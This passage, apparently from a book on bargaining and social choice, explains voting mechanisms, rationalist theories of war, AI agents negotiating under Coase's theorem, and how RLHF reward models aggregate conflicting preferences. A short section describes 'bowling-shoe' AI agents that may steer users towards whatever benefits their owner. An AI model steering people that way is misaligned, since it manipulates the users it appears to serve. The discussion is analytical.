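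Kidney exchange succeeds where a market would offend many people, because patients trade a kidney for a kidney instead of buying one. The conflict is also unusually easy to settle, since each patient wants something that another patient-donor pair can supply, and a patient who can't find a match is no worse off than before.

### Letting people buy votes

Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl has promoted, lets people show how much they care about an issue. One vote costs 1 credit, two votes cost 4 and three cost 9. Each extra vote costs more than the last, so people who care three times as much have a reason to buy about three times as many votes. If each vote cost the same, a few people who cared most could spend all their credits on one issue and outvote everyone else.

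Suppose 60 residents would each lose 1 point from a new skate park and 40 would each gain 3. The park would lose an ordinary vote, even though it would bring a net gain of 60 points. If the opponents buy one vote each and the supporters buy three each, the park wins by 120 votes to 60.

In 2019 the 41 Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used the method to rank 107 bills that needed funding. Each member had 100 tokens to spend, and an equal-pay bill came first with 60 votes. This shows that legislators can use the method, but the ranking was only advisory, and the members already belonged to the same party.

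Alessandra Casella and Luis Sanchez tested quadratic voting with two samples of Californians, using four initiatives prepared for the 2016 ballot. They estimated that the method would sometimes let a minority with strong feelings win, and that people would on average be better off than under majority rule. The participants knew their votes wouldn't change the law, so they had less reason to vote strategically than in a real referendum.

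Quadratic voting is also open to collusion. One person with 9 credits can buy three votes, but if she gives one credit to each of nine friends, they can buy nine. Equal budgets also don't show who cares most overall, because a person who is desperate about every issue gets the same 100 credits as one who hardly cares about any. If voters paid with real money, the rich could afford more votes.

### When money is the wrong measure

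The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism assumes that some sum of money would make up for any outcome. This is reasonable for a drain, but less so for a law on assisted dying. Someone who thinks the law would permit murder may say that no payment could make it acceptable. Such a person can block the law if the rules allow claims of any size, but a cap on claims would keep them from reporting their true view. When the dispute is over a sacred value, offering money can make opponents angrier.

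A given sum also matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. If each doubling of wealth is worth one point to everyone, as it is to Ana, then 1,000 units matter as much to someone who has 100,000 as 10 units do to someone who has 1,000. A rule that adds up what people would pay could therefore put a rich man's view ahead of a poor woman's livelihood. Pivato (2011), in *A fair pivotal mechanism for nonpecuniary public goods*, proposes weighting votes by wealth group, so that voters in every group have equal influence on average, and replacing the tax with a chance of having to pay one. This would stop rich voters from dominating, but it still couldn't set a price for something a person refuses to sell.

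Payments can also change what people want. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss village whether they would accept a nuclear waste site nearby, and 50.8% said yes. When the question included yearly compensation for each resident, support fell to 24.6%. Few respondents said they took the money as a sign of greater danger. Some had probably seen accepting the site as a civic duty and thought the payment looked like a bribe. The answers were hypothetical, but actual behaviour can shift similarly. When some Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, the number of late parents roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

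Real negotiations usually involve several issues. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, notes that economists have done little work on such negotiations when the parties can make payments and have private information about every issue. Results for a single drain or house may therefore not hold for a peace treaty.

### Who runs the rules?

All these methods need someone to collect the payments and carry out the decision, and people must trust that person. If Gina reveals that the drain is worth 60 to her, a government could use the information to tax her more heavily next year. That gives her a reason to lie now, even if the rule for this decision rewards honesty.

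People may also find it hard to tell whether a rule rewards honesty. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews attempts to train neural networks to run auctions. During training, a program searches for lies that would benefit a bidder, and the designers penalise the network for any the program finds. A weak search can miss profitable lies, so an auction that seems to reward honesty in training may still reward lies from cleverer bidders.

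The timing of an exchange can sometimes replace enforcement. No court will force a person to give up a kidney, so a donor could back out once their relative had received one. Surgeons therefore often perform all the operations in a swap at the same time. Timing matters less when a chain begins with a donor who wants nothing in return, because each patient then receives a kidney before their relative has to give one. If someone backs out, the next pair is disappointed but still has a kidney to offer in another exchange. In one American chain that began in 2007, ten patients received kidneys over eight months.

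## Why do people fight when both would gain from a deal?

Surgeons can protect a kidney swap by operating on everyone at once, so that nobody can back out after receiving a kidney, but two countries that divide a province have to trust each other for decades, and no court can enforce their agreement. Sometimes they fight instead, even though war kills people and destroys some of what they are fighting over. Both would have done better to agree beforehand to whatever division they end up with.

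The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that most explanations of war leave out why the two sides failed to make a deal that would have left both better off. A historian may be right that each side went to war because it expected to gain more than it lost, but the two sides could have avoided those losses by settling.

### The deals that beat fighting

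Suppose countries A and B both claim a territory worth 100 points. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning all of it, and each side loses 10 points from the fighting. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 points from war, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. So A does better with any peaceful split that gives it more than 50 points, and B does better with any that gives it more than 30. Both would therefore gain from any split that gives A between 50 and 70 points.

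This bargaining range is 20 points wide because fighting would take 10 points from each side. If A were stronger, with an 85% chance of winning, the range would run from 75 to 95, still 20 points wide. If the territory were worth 1,000 points and fighting still took 10 from each side, the range would be a much smaller part of the prize, but it would still exist. If the leaders disliked risk, the range would be wider, because they would prefer a safe share to a gamble.

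Like the two villages dividing their water, A and B have opposed interests in the prize but share an interest in avoiding a fight, so Baliga and Sjostrom write that contested territory and the balance of power can't explain war by themselves. The same reasoning applies to lawsuits, where settling out of court saves both sides legal fees.

Spite is an exception. Suppose A counts each point that B has as a point lost. War then gives A a score of 50 − 30 = 20, and A needs at least 60 points of territory to do as well in peace, so the range of acceptable deals shrinks to between 60 and 70. If B is just as spiteful, it will not let A have more than 60, which leaves only a 60–40 split that neither side prefers to war. Opposed goals therefore rule out a better deal only when each side wants the other's loss as much as its own gain.

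When two sides fight even though both would gain from a deal, something must keep them from finding one or sticking to it. Fearon considers three possibilities: each side knows things the other doesn't, one of them can't bind itself to keep its word, or they can't divide the prize.

### Bluffing

If B thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, it expects 60 points from war. A still expects 50, so together they want 110 points out of 100, and no split will satisfy both. Two rational leaders with the same information should agree on the odds, so if they disagree, at least one must know something the other doesn't. They could share what they know and avoid the war, unless they have a reason to hide it.

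When people fight, there is usually a deal that would leave both sides better off. Suppose A isn't sure how much a war would hurt B. There is a 60% chance that B would lose 30 points and a 40% chance that B would lose only 10. A makes one demand, and B must either accept it or fight.

| A's demand | If war would cost B 30 | If war would cost B 10 | What A can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | B accepts | B accepts | 70 |
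| 90 | B accepts | B fights, and A expects 50 | 74 |

A does better by demanding 90, despite a 40% risk of war. B can't remove the risk by saying it is ready to fight, because it would say so even if war would do it 30 worth of damage. To convince A, B would have to do something a bluffer wouldn't dare to do, such as mobilising its army, and that could itself start the war.

In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings had little effect on German leaders. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could win. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50% if it attacked at once, and Japan had much better intelligence about both armies. Yet Japan couldn't usefully share what it knew, because the Russians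 would not have believed a boast about Japanese troops, and a detailed explanation of how Japan planned to win would have helped them stop it.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two sides can fail to make a deal even when neither has any secrets. Suppose the territory yields 100 points a year for ten years, and the winner of a war in the first year would get all 1,000. A has a 60% chance of winning now, but from next year its chance will be 90%. Each side would still lose 10 points by fighting.

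| What happens | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| They fight in the first year | 590 | 390 |
| They split the territory 60–40 every year | 600 | 400 |
| A gives B everything in the first year, then uses its new strength | 820 | 180 |

Both sides prefer the steady split to war. But after the first year, B could expect only 80 points from fighting over the remaining 900, so A could offer it 80 and keep 820, instead of the 540 A would get in those years under the steady split. B knows that A will be tempted to break its promise of a steady split, so it attacks while it still has a good chance of winning. B fears the peace terms that A will be able to impose, even if it doesn't expect A ever to attack.

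German leaders had similar fears about Russia's growing army in 1914. Russia could have promised to restrain itself in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. A concession can also change the balance of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands from Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they thought he would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war.

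An advantage in striking first creates a similar problem. Suppose A's chance of winning a single war is 75% if it attacks first but 45% if B does. A can then expect 65 points from a surprise attack and B can expect 45. These add up to 110, so no split of 100 points can remove the temptation for both. Fearon doubts that this often causes wars on its own, because the leaders of 1914 had lived at peace for years with the same weapons.

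Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that in all these cases, one side can gain a lot of power quickly and can't convincingly promise not to use it. He found the same pattern in models of coups and civil wars. For this to cause fighting, the shift in power must be larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting. A slow rise is less dangerous because the two sides can adjust the deal a little each year.

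### Prizes that people can't divide

Some prizes seem impossible to share. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870, for example, arose partly from a dispute over which prince should become king of Spain. Fearon thinks such cases explain little about why people fight, because the side that gives up the prize can take money or a concession on another issue instead. France sold Louisiana to the United States, and Russia sold it Alaska. Rivals can also draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to share out building contracts.

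Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is never a separate cause of war. If A and B can't divide the territory, they can draw lots for it, with a 60% chance for A. A can then expect 60 points and B 40, compared with 50 and 30 from fighting. They don't do this because the loser may refuse to hand over the territory, which would be another broken promise.

A lottery could settle a dispute over a prize that people value like any other, if the winner were guaranteed to get it. But someone who holds Jerusalem sacred may find a lottery for it as offensive as putting a price on it, even though a war is also a gamble. A guarantee that the winner would get the city would not help, because such a person refuses the lottery itself.

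### How well does this explain real wars?

Powell thinks broken promises matter more than researchers had assumed, and private information less. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. By then each side usually knows a great deal about the other's strength, so bluffing can't easily explain why they keep fighting. In the 1930s Britain was unsure what Hitler wanted, but it went to war as it became surer. Days before the war, the British foreign secretary wrote that if Hitler really wanted land in the east, he saw no way to accommodate him.

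Powell adds that peace may require both sides to pay for large armies forever, so fighting a single war that removes the threat can look cheaper. A deal to disarm would be cheaper still, but each side would have to trust the other to keep to it.

The theory has some gaps. A rational leader who meets unexpected resistance in a crisis should conclude that the other side may be stronger than he thought, but Fearon knew of no clear case of this. The model also treats each country as one person, though a leader may gain from a war while soldiers and taxpayers bear the losses. If neither leader bore any of these losses, the range from 50 to 70 would shrink to just 60. Fearon considers such leaders very important but leaves them out of the model.

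The theory is also better at explaining why war is possible than at predicting when it will happen. States always have secrets, and no world court can enforce their promises, yet they are usually at peace. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular crisis ends in war is essentially random.

Even with these gaps, the theory weakens the pessimist's case. Self-interest and scarcity can explain why A and B quarrel over the territory, but not why they lose 20 points settling it. If secrecy and mistrust are to blame, people might avoid much of the damage without changing what they want. They would need easier ways to find deals and better ways to enforce them.

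### Coase's cattle

The British economist Ronald Coase made the optimists' best-known argument in 1960. In his example, a rancher's cattle stray into a farmer's field and trample the crops. According to Galiani, in *AI at Your Side*, Coase challenged the obvious answer, which is to restrain the rancher.

Suppose one more steer would earn the rancher 30 and destroy crops worth 50. If the rancher must pay for damage, he won't buy the steer. If he needn't pay, the farmer can offer him 40 not to buy it, and both gain. If the steer would destroy crops worth only 20, the rancher will buy it under either rule. So the rule affects who pays, but not the number of cattle. According to FindLaw, this result requires that liability be clearly defined in law and that bargaining cost nothing.

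Bargaining involves transaction costs, the costs of finding the other party, agreeing on terms and enforcing them. Econlib's *Ronald H. Coase* notes that Coase had earlier used these costs to explain why firms exist. Without such costs, people could arrange every task by separate contract.

In a large group, transaction costs can exceed the gains from a deal. Suppose a filter for a factory chimney costs 50,000 and is worth 10 to each of 10,000 residents. Together they would gain 50,000 by buying it. But if negotiating costs each resident 6 in time and fees, the total cost rises to 110,000 for a benefit of 100,000, so they will put up with the smoke.

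### An agent for everyone

Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI could almost eliminate these costs. (Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.) Everyone would have an AI agent, a program that uses information about its owner's wishes to bargain for them with other people's agents.

In one of Krier's examples, a delivery truck wants to use a street where a child with asthma lives. The family's agent asks for a high "clean air fee" and the neighbours' agents add smaller ones. If the fees total 6 and a detour would cost the delivery firm 4, the truck takes the detour. If they total 3, the firm pays and the truck uses the street. A neighbour in labour could use the street for free, because the residents want her to reach the hospital quickly. Such distinctions can't easily be written into a ban on traffic.

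Krier's other main example is a developer who wants to put up an ugly building in a residential neighbourhood. Today the two sides lobby the planning authority. With agents, the developer would have to find a price that every homeowner accepted. The building would go ahead only if the developer valued the site more than the residents valued the neighbourhood's character, and the residents would then be compensated.

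A homeowner might hold out for an absurd sum. To prevent this, Krier suggests that homeowners form a bargaining club. Each privately tells the club's software the least they would accept, and the software makes the developer a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Krier says that because everyone receives the same price, nobody gains by exaggerating.

Offering everyone the same price can prevent a deal that would benefit them all. Suppose three homeowners would accept 10, 20 and 60 for their homes, a total of 90, and the site is worth 120 to a developer. A single price that all three would accept must be at least 60 each, or 180 in total, so the deal fails even if everybody is honest. Paying each homeowner a different sum could solve this, but it would give them all a reason to exaggerate how much they need. Fast, cheap negotiating agents don't remove this problem, because Myerson and Satterthwaite's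 theorem holds even when bargaining is free.

Krier has two further remedies. One is to tax people on the price they say they would accept. At a rate of 1%, a homeowner who says she wouldn't accept less than $10 million would owe $100,000 a year. This would discourage bluffing, but it would also punish someone who really does value her home that highly. The other is to make residents who block a building compensate everyone who would have gained from it, such as tenants hoping for lower rents. This would give tenants a say they now lack, but it would take away part of the homeowners' original right, since they would have to pay to keep the street as it is.

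### What the economists expect

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity*, also expect AI agents to cut transaction costs sharply, but they leave open whether people will be better off overall. They expect gains where firms now profit from customers' mistakes, such as choosing phone contracts that don't suit how they use their phones. An agent can also bargain with many sellers at once without getting tired. It could ask questions that its owner would rather not ask, such as what maternity leave an employer offers.

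But everyone else will have an agent too. When AI makes it easy to write a tailored job application, each applicant has a reason to send more of them, and employers then struggle to pick out the right person. A reader of Krier's essay argued that some transaction costs are useful because taking trouble over something shows that a person cares about it. Websites may have to reintroduce such costs, for example by charging people to post.

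Sellers can also adapt. The internet mostly didn't make prices for the same product converge, although many economists had expected it to because shoppers could compare prices so easily. Shahidi and colleagues think firms may respond to clever agents by making prices even more confusing. Some agents will belong to the shop rather than the shopper. The researchers call these "bowling-shoe" agents, after the shoes a bowling alley lends its customers, and warn that they may steer people towards whatever suits the owner.

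An agent must also know what its owner wants. This is fairly easy when the owner is selling a house and mostly wants a high price and a quick sale. It is harder when the owner is buying one, because a buyer may care about dozens of things, from the schools to the light in the kitchen, and can't list them all. It is surely harder still when the issue is a law on assisted dying, because many people haven't worked out what they think.

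### Who starts with which rights?

Before two neighbours can bargain over noise, they need to know whether one has a right to make it or the other has a right to quiet. The answer can determine whether the noise is made, although Coase's result suggests that it affects only who pays. Suppose a party is worth 100 to one neighbour, and the other is a poor tenant who could pay at most 20 to stop it. If she owned the right to quiet, she wouldn't give it up for less than 200. The party therefore goes ahead only if the law favours noise.

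Krier accepts that rich people can bid more and that most people want more for giving up a right than they would pay to get it. Krier calls the choice of starting rights a constitutional one and would begin with the rights in existing law, leaving voters and legislatures to change them. That is a sensible place to start, but it leaves a hard part of the conflict to politics, because people who think the existing distribution of property is unjust won't accept bargains that take it as given.

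Krier expects agents to narrow some inequalities. Through their agents, ten thousand residents of a poor district could instantly form a coalition and demand a single price from a polluting factory. Organising such a coalition today would cost them too much. Governments could give everyone vouchers for a basic agent, much as they provide public defenders. But a poor family with an excellent agent is still poor, and may sell its clean air cheaply because it needs the money this week.

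Krier would therefore have agents cast equal votes instead of bidding on questions such as the character of a neighbourhood. Someone would still have to decide which questions should be settled by the market and which by a vote. A rich resident and a poor one may disagree about that as strongly as about the building.

### Rulers and attackers

The economist Acemoglu, in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem*, explains why bargaining often fails when one party holds political power. Suppose a king takes 50 a year from his merchants by granting monopolies to his friends. Open trade would make the merchants 200 richer, so they could pay him 80 to abolish the monopolies. But once they have invested, he can take more than the agreed 80, because nobody can make him keep his word. If he gave up the power to take more, the merchants might stop paying him. So the monopolies stay, although both sides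 know they could be better off without them.

Holcombe (2018) argues instead that high transaction costs keep people who lose from a policy out of the bargaining. The disagreement matters a lot for Krier's proposal. If Holcombe is right, cheap agents could bring those people into the bargaining and greatly improve politics. But if Acemoglu is right, the king could still rob the merchants even if they had the best agents in the world.

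A laboratory experiment gives Acemoglu some support. *The Political Coase Theorem* reports that players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even when this required shifting power between them. But the players had an experimenter to enforce their commitments, and a king has no such authority above him.

Krier calls this problem tricky and proposes ways to deter rulers from cheating. Agents would put a public price on what people own, so that everyone could see when a ruler seized it, and automated audits would look for bribes. This could restrain an elected official who fears voters or the courts, but it would do less to restrain a ruler who controls both and might also control the auditing software.

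Krier concedes that the agents can do little to stop somebody who wants to release a deadly germ, because that person does not want a deal. The state must stop him, and it must also run the courts that make the delivery firm pay its fee. The proposal therefore does not solve the problem of a lone person with a weapon that could destroy a city, and it depends on a government strong enough to enforce contracts but unable to abuse that strength.

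### Trading with people whose morals you reject

People can also bargain over moral aims. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines two groups racing to build an AI system that would let the winner decide the future of nature. Deep ecologists want to keep ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to end the suffering, even if that means removing most wild habitats. Each group has a 50% chance of winning and scores 100 if it wins and 0 if it loses, so its expected score from fighting on is 50.

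They could make a deal instead. The welfarists remove 60% of the suffering animals but choose those the ecologists will miss least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. The ecologists keep the big animals and some of every species. If each group thinks this is 60% as good as total victory, each gets a certain 60% instead of an expected 50%. The groups don't have to respect each other's values to make this moral trade, an exchange in which people with different moral views each give up something they care about less.

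The terms of a deal depend on each side's power. If the ecologists had an 80% chance of winning a fight, they would refuse any deal worth less than 80 to them, and the welfarists would have to settle for whatever they could get above 20. Tomasik says that "might makes right" in such bargains and sees no way to avoid this.

Some people would rather gamble on winning everything than accept a guaranteed share. Tomasik imagines someone who thinks that a happy brain twice as large is worth four times as much. To that person, half of the universe's matter is worth only a quarter as much as all of it, so a 50% chance of getting everything is better than a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such people are rare.

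Moral trades also seem less common than one would expect. In 2008 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that charities on opposite sides of the gun control debate could each divert some of their campaign money to a cause that both support. If their campaigns cancel out, neither side would lose anything. Tomasik had not heard of any organisation doing this. He suggests that each side may overrate its own campaign, or that donors may want to show which side they are on. Each side would also have to trust the other not to campaign in secret. These obstacles are much like those Fearon found between states.

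### When moral trade fails

Moorhouse and MacAskill are optimistic about trades between people who want different things. Most of humanity might want a pleasant version of ordinary life in our own galaxy, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible, wherever it exists. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the minority the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they want. Other groups could share the same resources. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom might agree to create a society of beings who have both.

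Trade helps much less when two groups each want all the resources for incompatible uses and never have enough. Suppose each wants to fill the universe with its own kind of life and values every galaxy equally. If they split the galaxies in half, each gets 50% of what it wants, which is worth the same to it as an even chance of winning them all. They would still avoid the losses from fighting, but they have nothing to swap. Groups that look alike can have this problem. Two religions that both want to devote everything to worship, but of different gods, have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist.

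Concentrated power is another obstacle. A trade can reflect only the values of people who have something to trade. If a handful of people controlled nearly all resources, they might bargain among themselves and ignore everyone else's moral views. Majority rule can also block trades, because a majority may ban something that matters little to it but a great deal to a minority.

Moorhouse and MacAskill worry most about threats. Suppose Alma and Bruno have 100 units each, and Bruno cares about animals but Alma doesn't. Alma threatens that unless Bruno gives her 20 units, she will spend 1 on mistreating animals, which he would count as a loss of 50. If he pays, she has 120 and he has 80. Both prefer this to Alma carrying out her threat, which would leave her with 99 and him with the equivalent of 50. So the payment counts as a mutual gain, but only because Alma made the threat to extort it, and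 Bruno ends up 20 units worse off than if she had never threatened him.

Better ways of keeping promises could make this worse. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that very advanced AI might make unbreakable contracts possible, which would solve the problem that ruined the bargain between A and B. But such contracts could also bind people to their threats. Today, Bruno might reasonably refuse to pay, because Alma would lose a unit and gain nothing by carrying out her threat. If an unbreakable contract bound her to carry it out, he could no longer expect her to back down.

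Even rare threats could do great damage if people sometimes carried them out. Suppose 5% of the world's resources went into carrying out threats, and the same resources could produce 20 times as much suffering as happiness. The harm would then outweigh all the good people did with the other 95%. Those who care most about others may be the least willing to make threats and the easiest to extort. A law against threats is the natural remedy, but Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that everyone would agree to one or that it would last. People who gain from threats would have strong reason to oppose it.

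## What happens when one AI system serves people who disagree?

An AI agent that bargains for one person can take that person's side, but a chatbot with millions of users or a program that ranks patients for a kidney transplant can't take everyone's. When the people it serves have conflicting wishes, the system will follow some and not others, even if its developers never thought about which.

### Serving the operator or serving society

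*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two meanings of "aligned" for AI systems. A system is directly aligned if it pursues the goals of its operator, the person or organisation that runs it. It is socially aligned if it pursues the goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects.

In one example, Mark builds a recommendation program to keep people on a social network for as long as possible, and it also makes them more politically polarised. If the polarisation dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed, meaning the program isn't doing what he wants, because he gave it too narrow a goal. If he doesn't care, the program is doing what he wants and the failure is social. Better engineering might solve the first problem, but it won't solve the second, because the harm falls on people who never agreed to it, and someone outside the company has to make Mark take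 them into account.

An operator who cared about everyone equally would close this gap, but Korinek and Balwit warn that such an altruist becomes a dictator whenever he is wrong about what society wants.

Society may also have no clear preference for an AI system to follow, since Arrow's theorem rules out a procedure that always turns people's rankings into a satisfactory collective one. Korinek and Balwit therefore require a system only to respect preferences that nearly everyone shares. Suppose nearly everyone prefers A to both B and C, but people disagree about whether B or C is better. A system that picks B when A is available is socially misaligned, but if only B and C are available, it can pick either. Korinek and Balwit expect near-universal agreement on many important choices, such as saving lives, and less agreement as a group grows.

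This is a sensible minimum, but it gives a system no instructions for cases where people disagree, and the system still has to act in those cases. Korinek and Balwit leave them to politics, but developers have often already settled them by how they train their models.

### How many judgements become one score

Developers commonly teach a chatbot what people like through reinforcement learning from human feedback. They ask people which of two answers to the same question is better, then use these judgements to fit a reward model, a second program that scores answers. Finally, they train the chatbot to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

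The scores are meant to predict people's choices. If one answer scores *d* points higher than another, the usual formula predicts that a share 1/(1 + *e*^−*d*) of people will prefer the first. A gap of 0 predicts an even split, a gap of 1 predicts 73% and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. A computer adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

Giving each answer a single score makes sense if there is a right answer and people sometimes miss it. If people disagree because they want different things, this method treats the minority's preferences as mistakes.

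Suppose 60% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them in the order B, C, A. Developers compare every pair equally often. Only the gaps between scores matter, so the table gives C a score of 0.

| Answer | Share who prefer it to A | Share who prefer it to B | Share who prefer it to C | Average share | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
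| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

B gets the highest score, although a majority prefers A to both B and C. This happens because everyone prefers B to C, which raises B's score, while 40% prefer C to A, which lowers A's. The scores predict that only 42% of people will prefer A to B, but 60% do. No set of three scores can match all three comparisons.

The Borda count also picks B. From 100 such people, B would get 240 points, A 220 and C 140. Halpern and colleagues give a proof that the reward model always ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, assuming unlimited data and a model that can give each answer any score. At the best fit, the predicted share of people who prefer an answer, averaged over its comparisons with the other answers, equals the true average. For A, the predictions are 42% against B and 78% against C, which average 60%. A higher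 score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores must rank the answers by their true averages, as the Borda count does. An and Du point out that developers can end up using this voting rule even when they mean to stay neutral.

B is a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last and 40% of people think A is the worst answer. Critics of the Borda count complain that it favours bland options over ones that some people love and others hate. As a shortcut, many developers replace the judgements on each pair with the majority's verdict before fitting the scores. This seemingly minor step changes the winner from B to A, because A wins both of its comparisons.

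The last stage of training can make a chatbot give one answer almost every time, even if that answer scored only slightly higher than the next. Suppose the chatbot was equally likely to give each answer at first. With mild training on these scores, it might give B 51% of the time, A 38% and C 11%. If the developers pushed ten times as hard towards high scores, it would give B 95% of the time and A only 5%.

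### What can go wrong, and some repairs

This kind of training has the same problem with near-identical options as the Borda count. Suppose the chatbot also writes three rewordings of B, and people split evenly between any two versions of it. A still has an average share of 60%, but B's falls from 70% to 58% because three of its five rivals are now copies of itself. A now ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind. This is a practical problem because chatbots often produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others, but developers must still decide how similar two answers must be to count as close.

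A reward model can also rank two answers in the wrong order even when everyone agrees which is better. It has to score answers it has never seen, so it relies on general features. If it could use only length, for example, and people usually preferred short answers, it would favour the shorter of two answers even where everybody preferred the longer. Real reward models use far more features, but researchers have proved that the same failure can occur in more realistic models. Unanimity is rare in practice, but the failure matters because unanimity is the clearest signal people can give a voting rule.

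Developers also learn little from comparisons about how much people care. An even split between two answers looks the same whether everyone is indifferent or each half would hate the other's choice. Under some conditions, developers could tell these cases apart by asking each person for two comparisons instead of one. They could then score each answer by how much each person values it, and combine those scores in ways other than adding them. For example, an answer worth 2 points to everyone has the same total as one worth 3 points to half the people and 1 to the rest, but the first ranks higher if people's points are multiplied.

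A more radical fix replaces the single score with a maximal lottery, which picks answers at random, with the odds set so that no other answer or mix of answers would beat it on average in a majority vote. For the village council whose votes formed a cycle, it would give the clinic, the school and the bridge a one-in-three chance each. When people's choices closely follow what benefits them, the lottery's worst-case guarantee on total benefit is at least twice as good as that of standard training, and no rule that sees one comparison per person can guarantee more. But when one answer beats every other, the lottery always picks it, so in the example it would always give A, the answer that 40% of people like least.

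Developers can also fit separate reward models to groups with different views, then show users several answers or let them choose. This works for many questions people ask a chatbot, though it may show them only views they already hold. It can't help with a decision that has to be the same for everyone, such as who gets the next donor kidney.

### Kidneys, food, chatbots and trolleys

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, worked out who gains and who loses when one system chooses for a group. They proved that a system trained on pooled judgements has the same average effect on each person as one that answers every question by picking a labeller at random and copying their choice. The proof relies on the same property of the best fit that produces the Borda ranking. The proof also assumes that the system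 gets the same mix of questions in use as in training, and that each person values an option as a weighted sum of its features.

If people label consistently, nobody gains by lying, just as nobody would if an election were decided by drawing one ballot at random. But a mild preference counts as much as a strong one, so if 99 people slightly prefer an option that would ruin the hundredth, the system will usually choose it. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that there is no limit to how much benefit can be lost in such cases.

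To see how much would be lost in less extreme cases, the researchers estimated each person's preferences from records of their choices in four areas. They then compared copying a randomly chosen person with choosing whatever brought the greatest total benefit, measuring benefit as the improvement over tossing a coin. One area was trolley problems, which asked people which of two groups to save when an accident would kill the other.

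| Decision | Benefit lost by copying a random person | Average majority margin (1 = unanimous) | Accuracy in predicting a person's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which patient gets a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| Which chatbot answer is better | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
| Who receives donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Whom to save in a trolley problem | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

The losses were smaller where majorities were larger. When deciding who should get a kidney, people mostly agreed about what should count in a patient's favour, such as the years of life a transplant would add, but differed over how much each factor should count. With trolley problems and chatbot answers, they often disagreed about whether a feature was good or bad.

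The trolley figure is the least reliable. The estimates predicted only 60% of choices correctly, when a coin toss would get 50%, and they did worse than a coin toss on a measure that penalises confident mistakes. Some of the apparent disagreement may therefore be error. The food data came from only 19 people, who made 45 choices each, while the chatbot data came from 2,387 people. The method also measures how much people care by how consistently they choose, so a decisive person counts for more than a hesitant one.

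In the chatbot data, pooled training, copying a random person, and even maximising total benefit each left some people worse off than if the system had chosen at random. Wojtowicz and colleagues then required that nobody's benefit fall below a set floor. This protected those who benefited least but reduced the average benefit, and higher floors reduced it more.

Nearly all of that loss came from a few people whose preferences differed sharply from the rest. The calculation protects them by giving their preferences extra weight, and everyone else would gain if those few people left. A floor at the coin-toss level ensures that nobody does worse than chance, but the majority may resent what they give up for it. It may also give people a reason to exaggerate how much a decision would hurt them.

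### Measuring conflict in a mixed group

*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure conflict in a group that may include both people and AI systems. In its simplest form, the measure is the chance that two members picked at random have incompatible goals on a given matter. If 60% want one thing and 40% want the opposite, the score is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. With two goals, the score peaks at about 0.5 when the group is evenly split, and with three equal camps it reaches about 0.67. The full version also accounts for how badly the goals clash and how much each member cares.

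One case study involves a customer, a shop and the shop's recommendation program. When the customer orders groceries, the three parties' goals are roughly the same. Late at night, the program's recommendations tempt the customer into buying clearance decorations that they later return. The case study rates the conflict between each pair of goals at 0.1 for food. For household goods, the ratings are 0.5 between customer and shop, 0.9 between customer and program, and 0.3 between shop and program. After allowing for how much each party cares, misalignment is 0.09 for food and 0.42 for household goods, or 0.26 overall.

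These inputs are assumptions, so the scores don't measure how misaligned any real shop is. But they show why calling a system simply aligned or misaligned can be misleading, since the same program can serve a customer well in one aisle and badly in the next.

The other case study mixes pedestrians with self-driving cars and covers eight kinds of traffic event, from hitting a pedestrian to running a red light. Overall misalignment is highest when there are as many cars as pedestrians, but it stays low even if their goals conflict completely, because pedestrians care little about most of the events. With an even mix, the researchers' formula gives about 0.11 overall but 0.35 for collisions with pedestrians, so the average obscures a much sharper conflict over an event that could kill someone.

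The measure also doesn't show whether a conflict can be reconciled. The two villages on the river each wanted all the water and all the land, so they would score as completely opposed on each issue, but both gained by trading water for land.

### The Habermas Machine

Voting rules and reward models treat people's judgements as fixed, but people sometimes change their minds when they hear from others. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built an AI mediator to help people discuss their disagreements. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought rational people would agree if they could deliberate under ideal conditions.

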